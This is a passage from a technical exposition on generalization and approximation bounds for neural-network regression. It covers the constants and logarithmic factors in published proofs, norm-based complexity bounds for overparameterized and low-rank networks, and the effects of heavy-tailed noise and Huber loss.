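The bounds are large partly because of how the network size is chosen. The published choices give the squared approximation error and the statistical error the same power of n, either n^(−1/2) or n^(−1/3), but ignore the logarithmic factors that multiply the statistical error. For the sparse network at n = 10⁶, this makes the squared approximation error 0.001 and the statistical error 36. A much smaller network would give a better bound.

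To find the right size, keep the logarithms when balancing the two terms. If the bound is

ε^(−a) logᵏ n/n + ε²,

the terms are equal when ε² = (logᵏ n/n)^(2/(2+a)). This is the original rate with n replaced by n/logᵏ n, so the logarithms act like a loss of data. For the sparse network, a million observations count as about 27.

| Result | Published power | Power after rebalancing | Value at n = 10⁶ | Below 1 from about |
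|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, perceptron | 8 | 8/3 | 11 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Kohler and Langer, perceptron | 6 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Farrell and colleagues, sparse network | 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 5,500 |
| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse network | 3 | 3/2 | 0.05 | 90 |

This requires no new theory, because the general bound of Farrell and colleagues holds for any network size. For the sparse network, ε^(−2) falls from 1,000 to about 5. That network would be far too small for a million observations, which shows why minimizing such a bound is a poor way to choose a network.

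### Tracing the constants in one proof

The actual constants are far from one. Farrell and colleagues keep most of theirs visible, so we can follow them through the proof. In terms of the pseudo-dimension V, their bound on the critical radius is

r* ≤ 72MK√(V log n/n), with K = 768C,

where C is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and M bounds the outcomes. With M = C = 1 the factor is 55,296, and squaring it gives 3.1 × 10⁹. For squared loss with M = 1, the Lipschitz constant is 6 and the squared factor is 1.1 × 10¹¹.

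The earlier network with 21,401 parameters has V ≤ 742,000. The next table shows what V log n/n implies for this network, first with no constant and then with the factors for M = C = 1.

| Factor on V log n/n | Value at n = 10⁶ | Below 1 from about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 million |
| 5.3 × 10⁶ (shortened proof) | 5 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3.1 × 10⁹ (published proof) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The middle row comes from removing three factors from 72MK. K includes a factor of 6 from a concentration inequality and a factor of 2C from passing from predictions to losses. Both belong in the bound on the excess losses, but they are unnecessary for the critical radius, which involves only differences between predictions, averaged over samples. The third factor, 2, absorbs a remainder of order 1/n, which is tiny compared with the main term. Removing all three leaves 2,304M for any loss.

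The full error bound improves less, because its radius also contains a term with the factor 8K/c₁, where c₁ is the lower constant in the quadratic-growth condition. With c₁ = 1 as well, this factor is 6,144. The constant on V log n/n in the squared error then falls from 3.8 × 10⁹ to 7.1 × 10⁷. Tracking constants more carefully can thus, on its own, shrink this constant by a factor of about 50, but the bound is still useless for this network at any realistic sample size.

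### Constants in the approximating networks

Even a bound with a perfect statistical constant would need a network that approximates the target, and the known constructions are enormous. Kohler and Langer's theorem for wide networks requires a width of at least

2^d · 64 · C(d+q, d) · d²(q+1) · K^d,

where C(d+q, d) is a binomial coefficient, K is the number of coarse cells along each axis and q is the largest whole number strictly below β. With d = 4 and β = 2, q is 1. The smallest grid the theorem allows has K = 2, and it already calls for 2.6 million units per layer. Two neighboring layers then have about 7 × 10¹² weights between them. The version with "fixed" width needs 9.3 million units per layer. Kohler and Langer say that they made no attempt to minimize these constants.

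Constants also affect the required depth. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires at least log₂(4 max(d, β)) · log₂ n hidden layers for an ordinary smooth target. With d = 4, β = 2 and a million observations, that is 80 layers, whereas log n is only 14. Using 80 instead of 14 for L in his factor L log² n raises the bound from 2.6 to 15, and the bound then doesn't fall below 1 until about 4 × 10⁹ observations. He remarks that deep learning is known to outperform other methods only on large samples, which may mean that its fast rates come with large constants.

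General formulas can also be much looser than a direct calculation. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) gives a bound on covering numbers with an explicit constant of 30. For the example network with weights between −1 and 1, this formula bounds the logarithm of the covering number at scale 0.01 by about 28 million. Applying the same grid argument directly to the network's 21,401 parameters gives about 538,000. Most of the difference comes from bounding the number of parameters by a multiple of width squared times depth, and from rounding up the logarithm to keep the formula short.

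### Which logarithms are necessary

The regression problem itself requires none of them, at least for ordinary smooth targets. A simple estimator shows this for one input. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the noise has variance 1 and the slope of the target is at most 1. Divide the interval into K equal cells and predict the average outcome in each. Within a cell of width 1/K, the target varies around its mean with variance at most 1/(12K²). The noise adds about K/n. Choosing K = (n/6)^(1/3) makes the squared error at most about

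0.83 n^(−2/3).

At a million observations, this means 55 cells and an error of about 0.00008. For the same targets and sample size, Kohler and Langer's bound, n^(−2/3) log⁶ n with the constant set to one, is about 700. Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound for compositions has no logarithmic factors, and he thinks the factor L log² n in his upper bound is probably an artifact of the proof.

But least squares over a particular network class may still have a logarithm in its error. Suppose the target is zero and the outcomes are +1 or −1 with equal probability. A million observations sorted by their single input typically contain a run of about log₂ n ≈ 20 equal outcomes. Four ReLU units can form a plateau that matches the outcomes in this run and is zero at every other observation. The average loss of this fit is about 20/n lower than the target's.

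Let h be the fitted network, which does at least as well as the plateau, and let ξ be the noise. Then

2E_n[ξh] − E_n[h²] ≥ (log₂ n)/n.

For a network of fixed size, the covering argument bounds E_n[ξh] by a term of order √(E_n[h²] log n/n). The two inequalities can both hold only if E_n[h²] is at least of order log n/n. A linear class with the same number of parameters has error of order 1/n. The logarithm from the covering number therefore appears in the actual error of small networks with unrestricted weights, because these networks can fit a chance run of noise anywhere in the input space. Fitting the run requires very steep edges, which a network of fixed size cannot produce if its weights are limited.

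The earlier bound on the squared critical radius, (V/(2n)) log(n/V), has a smaller logarithm for larger networks. For the example network, this bound reaches 0.01 at 210 million observations, compared with 1.6 billion for V log n/n. The rate still contains a logarithm, however. If V grows like n^(1/2), then log(n/V) is half of log n.

The factors L and log W are harder to avoid, because the lower bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues means that no general bound on V can do much better than WL log W. Limiting the weights does not help as much as one might hope. Ou and Bölcskei show that for perceptrons of width H and depth L with weights at most b ≥ 1, the logarithm of the covering number at scale ε is of order

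H²L[L log(H + 1) + L log b + log(1/ε)].

This is both an upper and a lower bound when H and L are at least 60 and ε is below ½, so the factor H²L² log H comes from the class itself rather than from loose counting.

### How Ou and Bölcskei remove the logarithms

A proof can still avoid logarithmic factors in the rate if the network uses its depth efficiently. Ou and Bölcskei prove such a rate for targets on [0, 1] with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. They use a perceptron of fixed width whose depth grows like n^(1/6). Its weights lie between −1 and 1, and they clip its output to the same interval.

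Such networks approximate the target with error of order L^(−2), so the squared error is of order L^(−4) = n^(−2/3). Because the width is fixed, the logarithm of the covering number is of order

L² + L log n = n^(1/3) + n^(1/6) log n.

The first term dominates as n grows. Dividing by n shows that the average squared error is again of order n^(−2/3), with no logarithmic factor.

This is possible partly because the log n from the covering number is added to L instead of multiplying it, so a depth that grows like a power of n eventually dominates it. Depth also reduces the approximation error, which offsets the factor L². In Kohler and Langer's wide network, by contrast, a depth of order log n mainly makes multiplications accurate, and it enlarges the class by a factor of log² n without improving the exponent. Their deep network does use depth to approximate, but this covering argument does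 not apply to it because it needs arbitrarily large weights.

With constants of one, the advantage appears only at about 24 million observations, where n^(1/3) overtakes n^(1/6) log n. The final constant depends only on the noise level, but it includes unspecified constants from the approximation theorem. Ou and Bölcskei state that the result extends to Lipschitz functions of any number of inputs, but do not give the details. Their theorem does not cover smoother targets, for which Stone's exponent is larger.

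### What a bound above one can still tell us

Van der Laan points out that a rate stated "in probability" does not specify its constant or the sample size from which it applies. A bound that holds at finite n improves on this only if someone works out its constants.

Some comparisons do not depend on the constant. For a fixed network, the statistical term is proportional to log n/n, so going from one million to two million observations multiplies it by 0.53 whatever the constant is. We can compare two designs in the same way. With ten inputs, six hidden layers of 63 units have 20,917 parameters, nearly as many as three layers of 100. But WL log W is about twice as large for the deeper network, so the bound on its statistical error is too. This is a reason to expect the deeper network to need more data unless its depth improves the approximation, but it is not proof, because the bound may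 be looser for one design than for the other. Comparisons between different theorems are less reliable, as the fixed-width example showed.

The exponent is the most useful part, and a simulation can test it. We would choose a known target, fit networks to samples of increasing size, and measure each network's squared distance from the target at fresh inputs. After averaging over repeated samples, we would plot the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of n. A pure rate n^(−a) gives a straight line of slope −a. If the error behaved like n^(−a) logᵏ n, the local slope would be

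−a + k/log n.

The logarithms would be easy to see at ordinary sample sizes. The table gives the average slopes between 10,000 and a million observations.

| If the error behaved like | Slope | Error after 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/2) | −0.50 | 10% of the original |
| n^(−1/2) log n | −0.41 | 15% |
| n^(−1/3) | −0.33 | 22% |
| n^(−1/2) log⁴ n | −0.15 | 51% |
| n^(−1/2) log⁶ n | +0.03 | 114% |

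A measured slope near −0.5 would therefore be strong evidence that the high powers of log n come from the proof and are not present in the error of the networks in that experiment. A slope of −0.41 would be harder to interpret, since it fits both n^(−1/2) log n and n^(−0.41). The network size also has to grow with n. If it stays fixed, the curve flattens once approximation error dominates, and the slope then reflects the chosen network more than the rate. A single target function also can't settle the exponent for a whole smoothness class, because Stone's rate is for the hardest targets and a simulated one may be much easier.

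## Bounding networks that have more parameters than observations

All the bounds so far grow with the number of parameters a network uses, and many networks have more parameters than observations. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. Even if its pseudo-dimension V were only as large as its number of parameters, V/n would be 50. Bounds for such networks have to measure complexity differently, usually by the size of the weights.

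### Where parameter counting stops working

Once V reaches n, the statistical term V log n/n is at least log n, which is too large to be useful. Localization cannot help if the class can take any values at the sampled inputs. For any signs σᵢ and any radius δ, such a class contains a function that differs from the target by δσᵢ at each input Xᵢ. On the sample, this function is at distance δ from the target, and the average of σᵢ times the difference is also δ. So R(δ) = δ, and solving R(δ) = δ² gives a critical radius of 1 at every sample size.

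A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units can take any values at n distinct inputs. Some direction gives the inputs distinct projections, so we can sort them along it and have the ith unit switch on just before the ith input. The first output weight then sets the value at the first input, the second sets the value at the second without changing the first, and so on.

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard data set, and found that ordinary networks could still be trained to fit the labels almost perfectly. These networks did no better than chance on new images, whereas the same architectures trained on the true labels classified most new images correctly, even without explicit regularization. A class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum, so its complexity cannot explain the success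 with true labels. A complexity bound that explains this success must use a smaller class that contains the networks trained on true labels but not those trained on random labels.

### Limiting the size of the weights

A limit on weights can replace a count of parameters in a complexity bound, as with linear functions w·x. If w has length at most K and the inputs have length at most 1, the earlier calculation for a linear class gives a Rademacher complexity of at most K/√n, regardless of the number of input variables.

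Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks. They measure each layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Consider all ReLU networks with L hidden layers, any width and no biases, for which the product of the layers' norms is at most K. For inputs of length at most 1, their bound is

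Rademacher complexity ≤ K(1 + √(2(L + 1) log 2))/√n.

The proof removes one layer at a time. For given signs and earlier layers, a layer with a fixed Frobenius norm does best by giving all its weight to a single unit, so width drops out. Removing the ReLU then costs a factor of 2. Earlier proofs multiplied these factors and ended up with 2^(L+1). Golowich and colleagues instead bound an exponential moment. Let S be the largest value of Σσᵢf(Xᵢ) over the class. By Jensen's inequality, for any λ > 0,

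E[S] ≤ (1/λ) log E[exp(λS)].

If we remove the layers inside the exponential, the factors of 2 end up inside the logarithm. What remains is the length of K·ΣσᵢXᵢ, which is at most K√n on average and concentrates around its mean. This gives

E[S] ≤ (L + 1)(log 2)/λ + λK²n/2 + K√n,

and choosing the best λ and dividing by n yields the bound. For 49 hidden layers, the factor multiplying K/√n is 9.3 instead of 10¹⁵.

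The bound is useful only if K is moderate, but K is often large even before training. A common initialization method draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of the unit's inputs. For the earlier network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, each hidden layer then has norm 14 and K is about 4,000. The bound falls below 1 only with more than 180 million observations, or 180 billion if each layer has 1,000 units.

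Golowich and colleagues say that assuming a bounded product is restrictive in practice, but they prove that some dependence on the product is generally unavoidable. If only each layer's spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is bounded, the complexity can still grow like the square root of the width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a size-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm for the first layer and spectral norms for the others.

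### Why a global norm bound gives a slow rate

The order K/√n cannot be improved for the whole class. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, measure each layer by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units, and again limit the product across layers to K. They give upper and lower bounds on the complexity of ReLU networks without biases and with inputs in [−1, 1]^d. With three hidden layers and ten uniformly distributed inputs, the complexity lies between about 0.20K/√n and 3.55K/√n.

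A limit on K also restricts approximation, and Maiale and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to show this. Leaving out constants and depth, the argument runs as follows. Place n inputs on a grid. Bumps of smoothness β can match any signs there at height n^(−β/d). If every such function lies within ε of some network in the class, then

n^(−β/d) ≤ K/√n + ε.

When β < d/2, we can choose n so that K/√n is half the left side, which shows that ε is at least of order K^(−2β/(d−2β)). So K must grow for the approximation error to go to zero.

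Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, work out the consequences for networks with one hidden layer. They use the fact that a sufficiently wide network with norm K can approximate a β-smooth target with error of order K^(−2β/(d+3−2β)), if β < (d+3)/2. Setting the square of this equal to the global complexity K/√n gives a squared error of order

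n^(−2β/(2β+d+3)),

up to logarithms. This was the rate in their own earlier work. It is what Stone's formula gives for three additional input variables.

### A local bound that does not depend on width

Yang and Zhou's networks have the form f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(wᵢ·(x, 1), 0), with inputs of length at most 1. They define the norm

κ = Σ |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖

and require κ ≤ K. If we replace one unit by a thousand copies, each with a thousandth of the output weight, neither the function nor κ changes, although the number of parameters goes up a thousandfold.

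Their main theorem bounds the local Rademacher complexity of this class, with the radius measured on the sample. For every 0 < δ ≤ K, every set of sampled inputs and every width,

R(δ) ≤ C δ^(3/(d+3)) K^(d/(d+3)) √(log(nK/δ))/√n,

where C depends on d. At δ = K this is the global bound again, apart from the logarithm.

The proof shows that a wide network with a limited norm is close to a narrow one. N units can approximate any network in the class to within order K·N^(−(d+3)/(2d)), so accuracy ε takes about (K/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) units. With d = 4, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 14 units, leaving out constants. Covering the weights of this narrow network gives

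log N(ε) ≤ C(K/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) log(1 + K/ε).

In Dudley's integral, the integrand is then of order u^(−d/(d+3)), and integrating it up to δ produces the power δ^(3/(d+3)).

The class is already star-shaped. Leaving out logarithms, the equation R(δ) = δ² has the solution

δ_n² = K^(2d/(2d+3)) n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

For a β-smooth target, balancing this against the squared approximation error gives K = n^((d+3−2β)/(2d+4β)) and a squared error of order

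n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log n,

which is Stone's rate with a single logarithm. The width must be at least of order n^(d/(2β+d)), but it has no upper limit. With d = 4, β = 2 and n = 10,000, the formulas give K = 5.6, at least 100 units, and an error of 0.01 before the logarithm. A million units would have the same guarantee. The theorem assumes bounded outcomes and clips the fitted network, and it holds with probability at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n^(d/(2β+d)) log n).

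The table shows how much localization improves the exponent for four inputs. The second target is a network with norm at most 1 and one hidden layer, which may be infinitely wide.

| Target, d = 4 | Exponent, global bound | Exponent, local bound | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness 2 | 4/11 | 1/2 | 6.7 times falls to 4 times |
| Network with norm at most 1 | 1/2 | 7/11 | 4 times falls to 3 times |

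The gain shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With d = 100, halving the radius lowers the local complexity by only 2%, and the exponent for the second target is 0.507 instead of 0.5.

The theorem requires β < (d+3)/2 because smoother functions already belong to the class for some fixed K. Their rate is therefore n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), which is Stone's rate for β = (d+3)/2, and the theorem gives no faster rate for smoother functions. The limit on β is 3.5 for four inputs and 6.5 for ten, so it matters mostly when there are few inputs.

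### Weight decay as a norm limit

In practice, people rarely impose a hard limit on κ. Yang and Zhou prove the same rates for the network that minimizes the average loss plus λκ, with λ of order n^(−(d+3+2β)/(2d+4β)) log n. They also show that this penalty is equivalent to weight decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights and biases.

The equivalence follows from ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. A unit with output weight 8 and an input weight vector of norm 2 contributes 16 to κ, but half the sum of its squared weights is 34. Rescaling the output weight and the input norm to 4 each leaves the function unchanged and lowers that half-sum to 16. At a minimizer under weight decay, every unit is already balanced in this way, so the two penalties are equal. The result requires a global minimum, and the right λ depends on β, though λ can be chosen by validation, as the network size was earlier.

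Wang and Lin analyze a closely related penalty and keep track of the width H. With noise variance σ² and target norm S, they bound the squared error by a constant times

S²H^(−(d+3)/d) + (σ² + S²) min{Hd log n/n, √(d log n/n)}.

For d = 6, n = 1,000 and all other constants equal to one, Wang and Lin's bound falls to 0.44 at three units, rises to 0.50 at five, and then declines towards 0.41. This resembles double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, but the peak comes from taking the smaller of two upper bounds, so the actual error may not have a peak. For very wide networks, Yang and Zhou's local bound has the rate n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), the same order in n as the first minimum of Wang and Lin's bound. Its constant depends on d in an unspecified way, whereas Wang and Lin give the dependence explicitly.

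### Deep networks with a limited path norm

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, extend the norm to deeper networks. For ReLU networks, their norm is at most the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. For the class with norm at most 1, they prove that the logarithm of the covering number at scale ε is at most of order

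(L + log d)/ε².

Their lower bound is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), which comes from networks with one hidden layer.

Whether localization helps depends on where the true order lies between these bounds. With the upper bound, the integrand in Dudley's integral is proportional to 1/u, so the integral depends on the radius only through a logarithm. The squared error then stays at order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. If the lower bound were the true order, deep networks would have the faster rate n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). Nakhleh and Nowak describe closing the gap as an open and apparently difficult problem.

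They do settle the case of one input, where depth enlarges the class by at most a constant factor. The covering bound for shallow networks, and with it the rate n^(−4/5), therefore holds at any depth. This is consistent with the sawtooth construction, in which each further layer doubled the number of teeth, because a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth has slope 2^s and functions with norm 1 have bounded slopes. A ten-layer sawtooth would need a norm of order 1,000.

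### Sparse activation and low-rank updates

Other recent bounds limit how much of a large network is in use. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study one hidden layer of H ReLU units of which at most k are active at any input in a fixed set. Inputs have length at most ρ, and the largest output weight times the length of any unit's input weights is at most K. Limiting the biases to b in the same way, they prove that the global complexity is at most

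CKρ min{k, √(Hk/n) log^(3/2)(2n)} + kb/√n.

For some input sets and distributions, a lower bound matches this upper bound up to the logarithm, provided the number of inputs is at least the smaller of n and H/k, so the total width still matters. If H = 10,000, k = 100, n = 1,000,000 and Kρ = 1, the complexity is 1, ignoring biases, constants and logarithms. It would be 10 without the limit on activity, and 0.1 if the network had only 100 units.

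The set of inputs on which the limit k applies also matters. Suppose the network has no biases and the limit applies on the whole ball of radius ρ. For almost every x, each unit with nonzero weights is active at either x or −x, so the network can have at most 2k such units. The complexity then falls to order kKρ/√n.

Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, connect norm-based and parameter-counting bounds by limiting sums of |w|^p with p below 1. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches the number of nonzero weights, and their bound on the gap between expected and average loss grows with the square root of that number.

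Fine-tuning offers a different way to use a large network with few observations. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained q-by-q weight matrix and adds the product of a q-by-r and an r-by-q matrix. With q = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, applies the critical radius to this class. The logarithm of the covering number is of order rq log(1/ε), so the local complexity is of order δ√(rq log n/n) and the excess risk is of order

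rq log n/n.

The size of the frozen network does not appear in the bound. The theorem assumes a bounded Lipschitz loss, quadratic growth around the best update, and a best update of rank at most r. It also assumes that the pretrained weights are independent of the fine-tuning sample. When the Lipschitz and curvature constants are one, the constant in the bound is at least 32,768, so the bound in this example falls below 1 only at about 26 billion observations.

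The paper also states a lower bound of order rq/n for every estimator that outputs a rank-r update, even when the true rank r* is smaller. This cannot be right for r much larger than r*, because an estimator that searches only rank-r* updates also belongs to the class the bound covers, and by the upper bound its error is of order r*q log n/n. Another theorem in the paper gives the rate r*q/n for adaptive estimators, up to logarithms. For plain least squares, a higher rank may still reduce accuracy. In 168 fine-tuning runs on three combinations of language model and task, validation loss first fell and then rose with the rank, and the rise was statistically significant in two of the three.

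### When trained networks have large norms

Norm-based theorems give loose bounds for a trained network if its norm is too large. Wang and Lin cite experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues in which common norm measures increased with network size and did not correlate with test error. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that norms can also grow with the number of training examples, n, fast enough that several published bounds increase with n.

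Nagarajan and Kolter raised a more basic objection too. Uniform convergence means that expected and average loss are close for every function in a class at once. They argued that it can fail even for the class of classifiers that training actually produces. An example similar to theirs has 100 observations with labels y = ±1. The first input equals y, and 10,000 further inputs are independent normal noise with variance 0.02. One gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to Σyᵢxᵢ. The classifier is right when y times its score is positive:

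- At a new observation, the first input contributes 100 and the noise inputs contribute a random amount with standard deviation 20, so the classifier is almost always right.
- At a training observation, the noise inputs contribute about 200 more.
- If we reverse the noise inputs of every training observation, the total becomes about 100 − 200 = −100, and the classifier is wrong nearly everywhere.

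The reversed sample is as likely as the original. So for a typical sample, training could have produced a classifier whose expected error is near 0 but whose error on that sample is near 1. No useful two-sided bound can hold over all the classifiers that training could produce.

One reply is that the basic inequality only requires the expected loss not to exceed the average loss by much, and in the example the average is larger. But Rademacher complexity bounds the difference in both directions, so a proof based on it still fails here. In 2020 Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proposed comparing the trained predictor with a simpler one for which uniform convergence does hold. In the example, we could drop the 10,000 noise weights and separately bound the effect of doing so. The same year, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro studied a linear regression problem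 in which uniform convergence restricted to functions that fit the sample exactly can explain why an exact fit predicts well, although two-sided bounds cannot.

Yang and Zhou's theorem avoids the problem by imposing the norm limit during fitting. K can grow with n, as their choice of K does. Their δ_n² tends to zero if K grows more slowly than n^((d+3)/(2d)), up to logarithms. For four inputs this threshold is n^(7/8), whereas the global bound K/√n tends to zero only if K grows more slowly than n^(1/2).

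A network that fits noisy outcomes exactly cannot have a norm below this threshold. If it did, the local bound would force its mean squared distance from the target on the sample towards zero, but that distance equals the mean squared noise, which does not shrink as n grows. With one input variable, the threshold is n², and a direct calculation gives the same order. Evenly spaced inputs are 1/n apart, so the fitted slopes are of order n and change at about n places, and these changes add up to order n². Yang and Zhou leave open whether the exact fit with the smallest norm converges to the target.

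### Choosing between size and norm

The table gives the order of the statistical term in each setting. The approximation error is additional, and it depends on the same restrictions.

| Network and fit | What limits complexity | Statistical term |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, V well below n, weights of any size | Pseudo-dimension | WL log W log n/n |
| At most s nonzero weights, each at most 1 | Number of nonzero weights | s(L log H + log n)/n |
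| One hidden layer of any width, κ at most K | Local norm bound | K^(2d/(2d+3)) n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) log n |
| Deep ReLU network of any width, product of norms at most K | Global norm bound | K√(L/n) |
| Rank-r update of a fixed q-by-q matrix | Rank of the update | rq log n/n |

The first two rows apply to deep networks with far fewer parameters than observations, and they allow targets of any smoothness. For a single very wide layer with weight decay, the third row gives Stone's rate if β is below (d+3)/2. For a very wide deep network, only the slower guarantee in the fourth row applies, and it requires the network's measured norms to be small compared with √n. Jiao and colleagues point out that norm-based analyses of this kind assume zero optimization error. If the network has more parameters than observations and training neither limits nor penalizes the weights, none of these rows applies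 without an analysis of the training algorithm.

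## Noise, dependent data and training that stops short of the best fit

The bound for deep ReLU networks assumes bounded outcomes, independent observations and a network that minimizes the average loss exactly. Each assumption can be relaxed, but relaxing some weakens the bound much more than relaxing others.

### Truncating light-tailed outcomes

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but very large values are so rare that a sample of a given size almost never contains one. Call an outcome sub-Gaussian if A = E[exp(cY²)] is finite for some c > 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability that |Y| exceeds b is then at most A·e^(−cb²). Choosing

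b = √(2 log n/c)

makes this at most A/n². With probability at least 1 − A/n, all n outcomes therefore lie between −b and b.

Clipping the outcomes at ±b doesn't change such a sample, so the fitted network is also the least-squares fit to the clipped outcomes. These are bounded, so the earlier theorem applies with M = b. Their conditional mean differs slightly from f*, but the squared L2 distance between the two is at most the expectation of Y² over the event |Y| > b. That expectation is at most 2A/(cn), which is negligible.

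The Lipschitz constant C of the squared loss grows in proportion to b. The statistical error is of order C²V log n/n, so truncation adds a factor of b², or one more logarithm. Suppose the target lies between −1 and 1 and the noise is standard normal. In a million observations, the chance that any noise value exceeds 7.5 in absolute value is about one in 16 million. We can then take M = 8.5, which raises the Bernstein constant from 36 to about 2,600. With a billion observations, the constant is about 3,700.

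Kohler and Langer clip at a multiple of log n instead of its square root, which adds two logarithmic factors to the bound. Gaussian noise does not make the extra factors from either clipping level unavoidable. Banerjee and Sarkar avoid them by using normal variables in place of random signs, and bounds based on the offset complexity avoid them under their own conditions.

### Heavy tails and the outliers a network can fit

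Incomes, insurance claims and customer spending often have tails too heavy for this argument. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, assume only that the noise has a finite pth moment, meaning that E[|ξ|^p] is bounded at every input, for some p ≥ 2. For least squares, they show that the statistical part of the squared error rises from order V log n/n to order

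(V log n/n)^(1−1/p).

A rough count explains the exponent. Suppose predictions cannot exceed 1 in size. A narrow spike of height 1 at an outlier of size y lowers its squared residual by about 2y. With p finite moments, the V largest of n noise values can be of order (n/V)^(1/p), and a network of pseudo-dimension V can place roughly V spikes. Together they lower the average loss by order

(V/n) × (n/V)^(1/p) = (V/n)^(1−1/p).

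A network with these spikes can have a squared error of the same order elsewhere and still have a lower average loss than the target. With p = 2, V = 100 and a million observations, the outliers are of size 100 and the squared error is of order 0.01, compared with 0.0001 under Gaussian noise. These figures again omit constants and logarithms.

Heavy tails also weaken the confidence statement. With least squares, the probability that the unsquared error exceeds D times the bound falls only as D^(−2p), apart from an exponentially small term. For p = 2, reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the bound on the squared error by about seven.

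The harm from heavy-tailed noise depends on the function class as well as the noise, because deep ReLU networks can produce narrow spikes that smooth functions cannot. Fan and colleagues cite a result of Arun Kuchibhotla and Rohit Patra that least squares over the smoothness class itself attains Stone's rate if the noise has p ≥ 2 + d/β finite moments. With d = 4 and β = 2, four moments are enough.

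### What Huber loss repairs

Huber loss equals half the squared residual for residuals up to a threshold τ and grows linearly, with slope τ, beyond it. A spike at an outlier then lowers the loss by order τ at most, which reduces the statistical error to order τV/n. But if the noise is skewed, the function that minimizes the expected Huber loss is no longer the conditional mean. Fan and colleagues show that the two differ by order τ^(−(p−1)), so the squared bias is of order τ^(−2(p−1)). Setting τV/n equal to this gives

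τ = (n/V)^(1/(2p−1)),

and a squared error of order (V/n)^(1−1/(2p−1)). In the example with p = 2, the threshold is about 22 and the error falls from 0.01 to about 0.002.

Balancing the statistical term (V/n)^ν against the squared approximation error V^(−2β/d) gives the convergence rate n^(−2βν/(2β+dν)), where ν is 1 − 1/p for least squares and 1 − 1/(2p−1) for Huber loss. The table shows the exponents for d = 4 and β = 2 and, in parentheses, the data needed to halve the squared error.

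| Finite moments p | Least squares | Huber loss, skewed noise | Huber loss, symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 (8 times) | 2/5 (5.7 times) | 1/2 (4 times) |
| 4 | 3/7 (5.0 times) | 6/13 (4.5 times) | 1/2 (4 times) |
| 10 | 9/19 (4.3 times) | 18/37 (4.2 times) | 1/2 (4 times) |

If the noise is symmetric, Huber loss causes no bias. A fixed threshold then gives Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors, even if the noise has only a finite first moment. Symmetry does not help least squares. If the noise is skewed, the right threshold for Huber loss depends on p and the smoothness, which are usually unknown.

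Fan and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match the first two columns up to logarithmic factors. These bounds apply to the worst network among those with nearly minimal average loss, so the exact minimizer could still do better. A simpler alternative is to clip the outcomes at ±τ and use ordinary least squares. Fan and colleagues expect a comparable rate for skewed noise, but clipping can introduce bias even when the noise is symmetric.

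### The small-ball method

The earlier proofs also used boundedness to show that the sample and population norms are close. In 2014 Shahar Mendelson proposed a way to do this part of the proof without boundedness. When the class contains the target, the basic inequality E_n[h²] ≤ 2E_n[ξh], where h = f̂ − f*, bounds the error at new inputs provided that E_n[h²] is not much smaller than E[h²]; it may be larger.

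The small-ball condition requires constants u and q such that, for every difference h in the class,

P(|h(X)| ≥ u‖h‖) ≥ q.

For a fixed h, at least qn/2 of the observations then satisfy |h(Xᵢ)| ≥ u‖h‖, except with probability at most e^(−qn/8). Hence E_n[h²] ≥ ½qu²‖h‖². A few very large values of h cannot violate this lower bound, because they only increase the average. A complexity argument extends the bound to all functions outside a critical radius.

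For linear functions of Gaussian inputs, the condition holds with u = ½ and q = 0.62. It fails for networks with unrestricted weights, because they can form spikes that are nonzero with arbitrarily small probability, so no single q works for all of them. If |h| is at most D, we can still show that |h(X)| ≥ ½‖h‖ with probability at least ¾‖h‖²/D², but this again requires the functions to be bounded. The noise term E_n[ξh] must also be bounded separately, so the method does not prevent a network from fitting outliers.

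### Time series and blocking

Successive observations of a time series are not independent, but observations far apart may be nearly independent. The β-mixing coefficient β_s measures the dependence that remains after s steps. It is the largest change that knowing the past can make to the probability of any event about the observation s steps later, averaged over possible pasts. A series is exponentially β-mixing if β_s is at most a constant times e^(−cs) for some c > 0.

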